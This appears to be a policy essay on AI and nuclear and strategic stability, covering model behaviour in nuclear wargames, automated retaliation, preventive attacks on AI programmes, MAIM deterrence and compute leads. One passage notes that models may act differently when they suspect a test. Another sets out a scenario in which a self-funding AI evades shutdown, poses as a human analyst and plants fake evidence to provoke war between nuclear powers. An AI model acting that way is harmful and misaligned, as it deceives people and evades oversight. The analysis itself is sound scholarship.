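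Models may also act differently when they think a situation is not real. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when researchers ask directly about nuclear use. Touchent got all nine models to answer by presenting the decision as an academic game, so their launch rates may be weak evidence of what they would do if they believed that people would die. A model that suspects its developer is testing its safety might instead become more cautious than usual. Human players also know that a wargame is not real, and Panda and Reddie suspect that people are more willing to use nuclear weapons in such games than they would be in a real crisis.

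### The case for and against automatic retaliation

A state could go beyond advice and let a machine carry out part of its nuclear response. The Soviet Dead Hand was only partly automatic. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Such a system can give leaders less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because they are sure of retaliation even if they are killed.

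Automation might also make nuclear threats more convincing, because a machine built to carry out a threat would not back down at the last moment, as a leader might. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO not to intervene. All three groups showed some sign of finding a nuclear threat more credible or more persuasive if a machine would carry it out, though the results were inconsistent. The drawback was that an automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague threat did.

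One objection is that an automatic system has no human operator who, like Stanislav Petrov, might recognize a false alarm. It would act on the alarm unless its designers had foreseen that particular error, and an enemy might deliberately feed it false data. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. These states are also the most likely to fear an attack on their leaders, and they may have the least money for testing such systems.

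Most uses of AI in nuclear forces are much less dangerous than this. Participants at the February meeting considered research a lower-risk use, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with tasks such as maintenance and finding software flaws. The federation also warns against letting systems bought for those tasks gradually take on more sensitive ones.

### Could an AI set two nuclear states against each other?

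Strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two nuclear states for its own benefit. They usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that the third party could now be an AI system acting on its own. He means an AI that earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing, which would make it hard to shut down.

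Such a system could try to cause a crisis between nuclear powers without having access to nuclear weapons or aiming for nuclear war. For example, if two nuclear powers started to regulate the data centres it depends on, a crisis between them might stop the regulation. In one of Panda's examples, the AI poses online as a human analyst and publishes accurate work on one country's missiles for a long time. During a crisis, it posts fake evidence that this country has moved warheads to a forward base. The rival's intelligence service believes the evidence because the source has never been wrong, and the rival puts its forces on higher alert. The AI could also forge messages between the two governments or pay a militia to start fighting on a disputed border.

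Each step is possible in principle, but the whole plan needs a lot to go right. The AI would have to support itself for long enough to build a reputation, and the fake would have to survive a check against satellite images. Panda says only that such systems are probably getting closer. People could use most of the same tricks, so governments already have reasons to confirm reports independently and authenticate messages. Discovering the AI would create a harder problem, because a government in the middle of a crisis might well assume that its rival was controlling it.

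### What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear powers have publicly promised, in varying terms, to leave decisions on nuclear use to people, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though it does not specify that a machine would launch the strike.

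In November 2024, under President Biden, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. In its own account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

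Bessent's version would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, so it would go significantly beyond the 2024 statement if both governments confirmed it in writing. But requiring a person to be "involved" or in "control" doesn't specify how much time that person must have, or whether AI may choose the options. A president with two minutes to approve a strike that a model had recommended would arguably meet both requirements.

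## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme before it pays off?

A crisis could also be about AI itself. In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Israel's leaders feared it would build some within a few years. A state falling behind in AI might reason the same way about a rival's data centres.

### Why promises may not prevent a war

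Suppose two states share an income of $10 billion a year for ten years. If they split it equally, each gets $50 billion. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning the whole $100 billion, but the war costs each of them $10 billion. Each can therefore expect $40 billion from fighting, which is less than it would get from peace.

Now suppose one of the two states will be strong enough in a year to take everything. It can hand over all of the first year's income and promise a fair share of the rest, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The other state can count on only $10 billion from peace, so it attacks. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that it can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims.

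Whether a state would attack depends heavily on how fast AI shifts the balance of power. AI might bring steady gains, abrupt gains, or extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas. If the gains are steady, the balance shifts a little each year, and the lagging state has time to copy, adapt or bargain. It might still end up far behind, but a war would usually do it more harm than waiting another year.

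Abrupt gains are more dangerous because they are closer to the worked example. The lagging state would also have to attack before the jump, when it has the least evidence that one is coming.

If AI becomes extraordinary only in narrow areas, the lagging state can often deal with the specific danger more easily than by attacking, for example by replacing its codes if the rival has a model that breaks them. The exception would be a narrow ability that threatened its nuclear forces, such as reliable submarine detection. AI in late 2026 looks partly like this narrow case, since models can solve famous problems in mathematics but fall short of an employee's standard in ordinary office work. But METR estimates that time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, double every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, which could feel abrupt to a government that reviews its strategy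 every few years.

### When would an attack seem worthwhile?

A simple rule brings the main considerations together. The lagging state expects to gain from an attack if

*chance that sabotage works × chance that the rival's lead becomes decisive × loss if it does > expected cost of the attack*

A decisive lead is one so large that other states can no longer resist. Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of working, and the lagging state would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead and 10 if it attacked. If its leaders see a 2% chance of a decisive lead, attacking prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1, which is less than 10, so they should not attack. If they see a 50% chance, it prevents an expected loss of 25, so they should. A change in the leaders' forecast can therefore change their decision even if the rival's programme stays the same.

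The table applies the rule to three kinds of attack. The numbers are invented, and the last row counts nuclear war as a loss of 200 for the attacker.

| Attack | Chance it works | Expected cost | Worthwhile if the chance of a decisive lead is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Missile strike that stays limited | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| Missile strike with a 20% risk of nuclear war | 50% | 50 | never worthwhile |

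Leaders who doubt that AI will transform the balance of power might still approve a cyberattack on a rival's programme, because they would have little to lose by it. Open attacks on a nuclear power make sense only to leaders who are convinced they are about to lose everything, or who think the risk of nuclear war is small.

The rule also assumes that successful sabotage ends the danger, but sabotage would often only delay it. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, ruined about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. Suppose an attack on an AI programme gave the lagging state an extra year and a 30% chance of using that year to catch up or reach an agreement. The expected benefit would fall from 25 to 7.5, less than the 10 the state would lose by attacking.

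Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that affect how likely such an attack is. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This makes advising governments difficult, because officials who don't understand what AI may do can't prepare for it, but officials who take the boldest forecasts seriously have more reason to attack. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He admits that AI companies have a louder voice on the subject and strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment.

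### How likely is an attack between nuclear powers?

States have mostly attacked weapons programmes in countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it, but did not act. China tested its first bomb the following year.

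In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that data centres become strategic targets as AI becomes an instrument of national power, and that this has already happened. The attacks are good evidence that data centres are exposed. But because Iran was already at war, they are very weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

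Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme before it pays off. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Attacks on data centres seem more plausible during such a war than as a sudden strike in peacetime.

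The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, questions whether a lead in AI could be decisive. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects a nuclear state that loses the AI race to be similarly secure if it can still retaliate, which even very advanced AI would struggle to prevent. If leaders accept this argument, the second term in the rule becomes small and an open attack makes little sense.

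The lagging state may also do better to steal the leader's models than to attack its programme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that developers can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, so competitors may always be able to catch up. Mueller similarly suggests that China might let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, spy on the results and try to put them to better use. A state doing this would lose from an attack on the laboratories it was copying. But if the leader secured its models against theft, its rival would lose this way of keeping up and might find sabotage more tempting.

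### Racing instead of attacking

A state that fears falling behind can also try to deploy its own system first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states that must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy bears a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the system is safe and produces value *V*. The follower gets a share *S* of that value and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise, the system causes a catastrophe in which each state loses *D*.

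*leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D*

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however bad the catastrophe would be. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because both states rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody deployed it.

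Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000, and the follower gains nothing. A state would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it should expect a loss until AGI is worth more than 262.5. A catastrophe ten times worse would raise the second threshold to 2,512.5 without changing the first.

Tan assumes that the leader would gain complete military, political and economic control, leaving the follower with a share close to zero. Fearon's argument about North Korea is a good reason to doubt this, since a nuclear-armed follower would probably keep its independence. However, the suicide region doesn't depend on total dominance. If the follower got 40% of the value, the region in this example would still run from 62.5 to 437.5. It would disappear only if the follower's share reached about 49%.

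The more doubtful assumption is that waiting achieves nothing because the rival will deploy anyway. In Tan's own equations, a system becomes safer the longer developers work on it. If one state's waiting led the other to wait too, both would face a smaller risk of catastrophe, and that risk would no longer cancel out when a state compares deploying with waiting. The model therefore describes a race between states that no longer try to influence each other.

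Leaders who trust only their own engineers would be even more likely to rush. If a state believes its system is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, leading is worth an extra 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. It would then deploy first to stop the rival from doing so, even if AGI had no economic value. This extra value grows with the size of the catastrophe the state fears, so the leaders most afraid of AGI could be the quickest to deploy it.

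In Tan's model, states can only race or wait, but a real state that expected to get nothing as the follower could also attack its rival's programme. It would have the most reason to do so if it was too far behind to win the race.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state trying to dominate through AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so rivals will sabotage the project before it gets that far. If states expect this, they should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and they want governments to make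 it more stable.

A state would first use spies to learn what a rival was building, then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a model's training so that it performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider them probably unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

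The standoff works only if a state can notice a dangerous project in time, disrupt it, and convince its rival that it will. The rival must also prefer slowing down to fighting back. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that attacks would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid false alarms.

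#### Where is the line?

Other countries could detect and date China's 1964 nuclear test. AI has no obvious equivalent. A company can give its models a little more of its research to do each month without any one month standing out. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks models can handle would roughly triple while governments spent six months arguing about whether a rival had gone too far.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that a state doesn't need an exact line, because it can begin with minor sabotage and do more if the rival continues. Vagueness can even help, since, as Mueller notes, an opponent who knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it. But secret sabotage is a poor warning. Stuxnet made Iran's centrifuges fail while their instruments showed normal readings, so the engineers did not know for a long time that they were under attack. A developer whose model trained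 badly might similarly blame a bug and try again. To warn the rival clearly, the attacker would have to reveal itself, which would make retaliation more likely.

#### Hidden and dispersed projects

A finished model is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and would fit on a portable hard drive. Once the developer has copied it elsewhere, destroying the data centre that trained it does not destroy the model. An attacker would have to strike before training ended or destroy most of the computers that could run the model.

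Spreading training across several sites would also help the developer. If it could finish training at any one of five sites, and an attacker had an independent 80% chance of destroying each, the attacker's chance of stopping the project would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The usual reply is that the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and cooling, even if outsiders can't tell what is happening inside. Dispersal also slows training, because the sites must exchange huge amounts of data. So MAIM is more credible against a project that needs one enormous site than against a model that already exists or can be trained in many places. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

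#### Escalation

The United States and China would each probably treat a missile strike on their data centres as an act of war. Mueller expects both countries' nuclear arsenals to discourage large attacks, but he is equally sure that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold for such a response lies.

Threatening to destroy an attacker's own AI industry might not deter the attack. Mueller, citing *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), says that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its AI industry to destroy its opponent's more valuable one. The leader would therefore have to threaten something the attacker values more, which would make a wider war more likely.

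Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that states would usually try quiet sabotage first, and that it might be enough. But the methods least likely to start a war are also the least likely to stop a determined government for long. If a cyberattack delays the rival by three months, the attacker soon has to choose again between accepting defeat and doing something more dangerous.

#### Is it really like nuclear deterrence?

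Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait because it knows its surviving weapons could devastate an attacker. It doesn't have to act on a rumour or guess what the enemy will be able to do next year. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that waits too long loses its chance to stop a rival's programme, so it has to strike first on incomplete intelligence. This is almost the opposite of crisis stability. The punishment is also much milder than nuclear retaliation, because a government can rebuild a data centre and retrain a model.

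Governments also cannot easily create the necessary vulnerability. Mueller points out that states are vulnerable to nuclear attack mainly because physics makes missile defence so difficult. To keep American AI open to sabotage, the US government would have to persuade many private companies to leave expensive facilities exposed.

Tan contrasts an AI race with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because a state that holds back can expect to survive. In the race Tan describes, holding back offers no protection, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not restrain anyone.

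Hendrycks and colleagues say only that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would resemble nuclear deterrence, and their argument could survive even if the comparison failed. Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme for years although the two countries were not in a state of mutual assured destruction, but that campaign eventually led to open war in June 2025. MAIM is quite a plausible description of how rivals might use hackers and spies against each other's AI projects, but it is much less convincing as a plan for keeping the peace.

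### Ways to make an attack less attractive

Mueller groups the alternatives into protecting the target, threatening the attacker and reassuring the attacker. In terms of the rule, protection lowers the chance that sabotage works, threats increase the loss a rival expects from attacking, and reassurance reduces the loss it expects from holding back. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours combining restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

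#### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They prioritise avoiding disaster however AI develops and keeping as many options open as possible, rather than winning the AI race or slowing it down.

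Resilience makes an attack less worthwhile by lowering its chance of success. If backup sites and better security cut the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 20%, the expected benefit of an attack falls from 25 to 10, which only equals the cost of attacking, even for a rival that sees a 50% chance of a decisive lead. Countermeasures also reduce the benefit of attacking, because a state that can cope with its rival's new weapons has less to fear from falling behind.

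This approach has a considerable advantage over most others because it doesn't require trust. But Mueller warns that a state pays for protection in advance, that companies may resist the loss of efficiency, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. A rival that relied on being able to sabotage American AI might even attack before the new defences were ready.

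#### Can shared danger produce cooperation?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games, the first of which is a prisoner's dilemma. With illustrative numbers, each state might gain 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other, while a state that sabotages a cooperative rival gains 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Whatever its rival does, each state gains more by sabotaging (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both do so and end up with 1.

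Repeating such a game often helps states cooperate, because a state that cheats can expect punishment in the next round. In Root's models, however, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes more plausible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

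This seems to contradict Tan, who finds that shared danger does not deter anyone. The difference probably comes from when states choose. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, states decide whether to race at all, and cooperation can last if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's model starts later, when each state assumes the other is racing. If both models are right, governments have a better chance of agreeing on limits before they become convinced that the other side will never stop.

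#### Could the leader prove that it will show restraint?

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. Ordinary promises are weak because AI might make the country so powerful that today's penalties for breaking its word would no longer matter, and because future leaders might have different goals.

Spending money to show goodwill doesn't solve the problem. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it builds its lead, so it would spend the money too. It might work better for the leading state to place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. But a sum that seems enormous now could seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

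The United States could also try to make abuse technically difficult. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. A rival would then have to be sure that the models followed these instructions, that nobody had retrained them, which can be done cheaply, and that there was no secret model without the instructions. Even a model that refused to help with an attack might contribute to ordinary research that later made one possible, or help build a successor without the same limits.

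It may not reassure China much either that private companies develop American AI. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest accept that none of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive lead and be hostile. Real governments are less certain. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The combined chance is 12.5%, so the expected benefit of the missile strike in the earlier example is 0.5 × 0.125 × 100 = 6.25, which is below its cost of 10. Imperfect reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent an open attack. The covert cyberattack would still be worthwhile,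 because its expected benefit would be 2.5 and its cost 0.2.

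## Does more computing power give a state more power?

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI compute could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. The United States' lead over China is about fivefold. By Segal's figures, in May 2025 it had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure based on how well groups of AI chips work together, and China had 15%. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Whether a lead in chips could produce a lead in superintelligence depends on what the chips are used for.

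### How chips become ability and labour

A state can use compute to train a better model or to run the models it already has. The returns to training fall off steeply by one measure, a model's error in predicting text. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that this error falls by roughly 10% each time a developer uses ten times as much compute. At that rate, a state with 1,000 chips would need 9,000 more for the first 10% reduction and another 90,000 for the second.

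A small drop in a model's error rate can still make a big practical difference. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. Pruet and colleagues add that mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together, so the first group to reach one important threshold may be the first to reach many.

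Once a model is trained, computing power becomes something like labour, because ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies or let each copy reason for longer. According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* argues that this could produce superintelligence even if no single model ever became better than a person. A thousand copies that multiplied tenfold every year would number 100 million after five years.

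Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. They accept that this output has not yet changed the foundations of national power, and suggest that people may not have learned how to use so much AI labour. Similarly, factory owners first used electric motors to replace one central steam engine, and gained much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor.

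### What a tenfold lead would buy

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. A state whose AI agents can make 100 attempts a day has a 63% chance of solving the problem on the first day. A state whose agents can make only 10 a day needs about ten days on average. But if the solution then needs a 100-day experiment, the first state finishes after about 102 days and the second after about 110. The first state's advantage also shrinks if its extra agents keep trying the same approaches.

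OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gives a rough sense of how much time more computing power can save. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours, so a tenth as many would have needed about 37 days to do the same amount of work. A month's lead could be very valuable in codebreaking but would matter much less in developing a new submarine.

A tenfold lead would matter more if the smaller state could not do the task at all, which could happen if an important ability required a training run beyond its means. If the most important abilities require far more compute than developers have used so far, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries would risk military irrelevance. If they require little compute, small groups might develop dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how much they require, so a state can also spend too much on compute and fall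 behind a rival that spent the money on something more useful.

### Planning further ahead than the enemy

In military planning, for example, a modest advantage in compute might have a sudden effect. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably judge, given limited time and compute and imperfect information. Some plans are traps, which look good to a planner who cannot see enough moves ahead. A side that can see one move further than its opponent can set traps that the opponent cannot recognise.

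For example, an army might consider moving its fuel from scattered depots to a single port. The first move gains 3 points by freeing trucks, the second gains 2 through faster deliveries, and the third gains 1. On the fourth, the enemy attacks the port and the army loses 10. Leaving the fuel in the depots would be worth 0. The table assumes ten possible choices at each move.

| Moves examined | Apparent value of using the port | Sequences to check |
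|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 4 | −4 | 10,000 |

A planner who looks three moves ahead will choose the port, but one who looks four moves ahead will reject it. An enemy who sees the fourth move could encourage the mistake of choosing the port by raiding the scattered depots.

In this example, ten times the compute adds exactly one move of lookahead. Chess programs can search up to twice as far ahead by ignoring moves that cannot affect the result, so tenfold compute might add two. The extra depth is extremely valuable if the trap closes on the fourth move, but has no value if both sides can already see the trap or if neither can.

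Traps can be worth setting even when they usually fail. If a state gains 10 points when the enemy falls for a trap and loses 1 when the enemy doesn't, it comes out ahead on average if the enemy falls for the trap more than about 9% of the time. A state that believes its rival plans less deeply than it does therefore has a reason to set many traps.

There is very little evidence that more computing power gives a state this advantage in real operations. Pruet and colleagues support the argument with a paper on how language models solve problems and a theory of how people reason in games. Deeper search clearly wins in chess, where the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. In war, a planner who is right about each step 80% of the time will be right about all four steps of a plan only 41% of the time, so looking further ahead soon becomes guesswork. An army can also protect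 itself from traps it can't foresee, for instance by keeping some fuel away from the port.

### How much compute, and how soon?

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of a country's AI resources. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. Quality matters because a weak model, even if it produces a huge amount of text, may not solve a problem that a better model can. Compute Mobilization Latency is how long it takes for computing capacity to become available after a government decides to use it for a national purpose.

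In a crisis, how quickly a state can redirect its chips can matter more than how many it has. For example, one state might have five million chips but need a year to redirect them, while another has half a million equally good chips and needs a week. The table shows how much work each state's chips could do for its government, in chip-weeks (one chip running for one week).

| Weeks after the decision | State with 5 million chips | State with 500,000 chips |
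|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 5.5 million |
| 52 | 0 | 25.5 million |
| 58 | 30 million | 28.5 million |
| 104 | 260 million | 51.5 million |

The larger state's chips become available too late to help in a three-month crisis. In a long war, the larger state catches up with the smaller one less than six weeks after its chips become available, and by the end of the second year it has done five times as much work.

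However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that all five million chips arrive at once. If the larger state redirected them in equal weekly batches over a year, it would overtake the smaller one in less than ten weeks. If it redirected a tenth of its chips in the first week, it would never be behind. A useful measure would therefore show how much computing power a government could have after a week, a month and a year, not just when the last chip arrives.

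A company can quickly move chips from one use to another. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% over the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A government would probably find it easier to redirect chips than to put in place the contracts, legal powers and secure networks it needed to use them. It would also have to leave some computing power for hospitals, banks and factories.

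### How a lead in chips becomes a lead in time

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses an estimate that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling compute every six months. At that rate, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current models in about 20 months, and a state with a fifth could do so in about 14 months. Neither would need to buy more chips, provided it learned the same methods.

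Both sides are also buying chips. If each side's training compute also grew about 4.5-fold a year, in line with an Epoch AI estimate that Pruet and colleagues cite, the delay would fall to about ten months for the state with a tenth of the leader's compute and seven months for the state with a fifth. The leader would keep advancing too, so the follower would stay that far behind.

The seven-month figure is close to the real gap between American and Chinese models. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that China's best models lagged behind America's by "several months or more". In the cyber tests described earlier, open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the leading models. This agreement may be partly luck, because a country's total computing power differs from the computing power behind its best model, and because followers also copy leaders.

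A state can bring its models closer to the leader's by copying, but copying doesn't give it more chips to run them on. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists espionage, leaked model files, distillation and clever training on older hardware as ways to catch up quickly, but points out that the chips, infrastructure and skilled people behind a model may be much harder to reproduce. A state that stole the leader's best model but had a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies. The stolen model would help it more with tasks that one good agent can do than with tasks that need thousands of agents.

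A lead of the same number of months can also matter more as AI progress speeds up. When the length of the tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months, AI with a seven-month lead could complete tasks twice as long. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks nearly four times as long.

### AI that helps to build better AI

The leader could pull further ahead if its models helped develop their successors. It would then use compute both to run experiments and to do much of the work of research staff. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave different accounts of how far this had gone.

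OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company said its agents now qualified as an automated "research intern", and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

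Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

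Part of the disagreement comes from what the companies measured. OpenAI mostly counted activity, such as agent hours, experiments and completed tasks, while Google DeepMind's index measured how good the models had become. More activity doesn't necessarily bring equally fast progress, and OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its figures. Google DeepMind's October evidence is therefore the better guide to whether progress had sped up by then, though this may have changed since. Kavukcuoglu's remark is much weaker evidence, because it came without a comparable measurement and companies benefit from appearing to pull ahead.

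Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to more compute, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other obstacles. If research came to depend less on scarce human experts and more on chips, a tenfold advantage in chips would be worth more than it is today.

### What growth models assume

Economists can use growth models to test whether an early lead would last. Sytsma models two economies that compete in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. At the same time, imitation wears down the leader's advantage in quality, and its advantage in use fades as the market fills up. If AI doesn't directly speed up its own development and chips are plentiful, the lead grows when

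*learning from use × extra use from better AI > fading of the lead in quality × fading of the lead in use*

Each term is a yearly rate. If both leads would fade by 20% a year on their own, the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lead shrinks if both terms on the left are 0.1, because their product is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, because their product is then 0.09. When chips are scarce, the leader can also extend its lead by spending its extra income on more hardware.

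Sytsma simulated thousands of versions of this race. The lead eventually faded in only about 20% of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. An economy that started equal to another would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to get that far ahead.

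These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. About 96% of the hundredfold leads occurred in simulations where having a lead in AI quality directly made the lead grow. The setting for this effect could range from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero made the lead self-reinforcing, so more than 60% of the simulations included the effect from the start. Sytsma derives the upper limit by assuming that automated research would make software progress four times as fast and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and reliably, and it leaves out accidents, alliances and most political reactions.

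Extending the leader's head start from three months to two years barely changed how often the lead faded, but it made the largest gaps more common. This suggests that starting with ten times the compute matters less than whether the leader can use it to keep improving faster than others can copy.

Self-improving AI could also make it harder for a follower to limit the gap. Sytsma tested a package of measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth, introduced once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the measures prevented a hundredfold gap in about 68% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of cases with it.

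Epoch AI's growth model of the world economy links training compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. As Pruet and colleagues summarise it, AI would double world productivity in three years if AGI needed a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. If training compute grew 4.5-fold each year, developers would reach a run of that size in about five years, but productivity would start to rise earlier, before AI could do every task. The figure of 2,500 is an assumption, and the true requirement could be far higher or lower. A doubling of world productivity also wouldn't show which countries would gain most.

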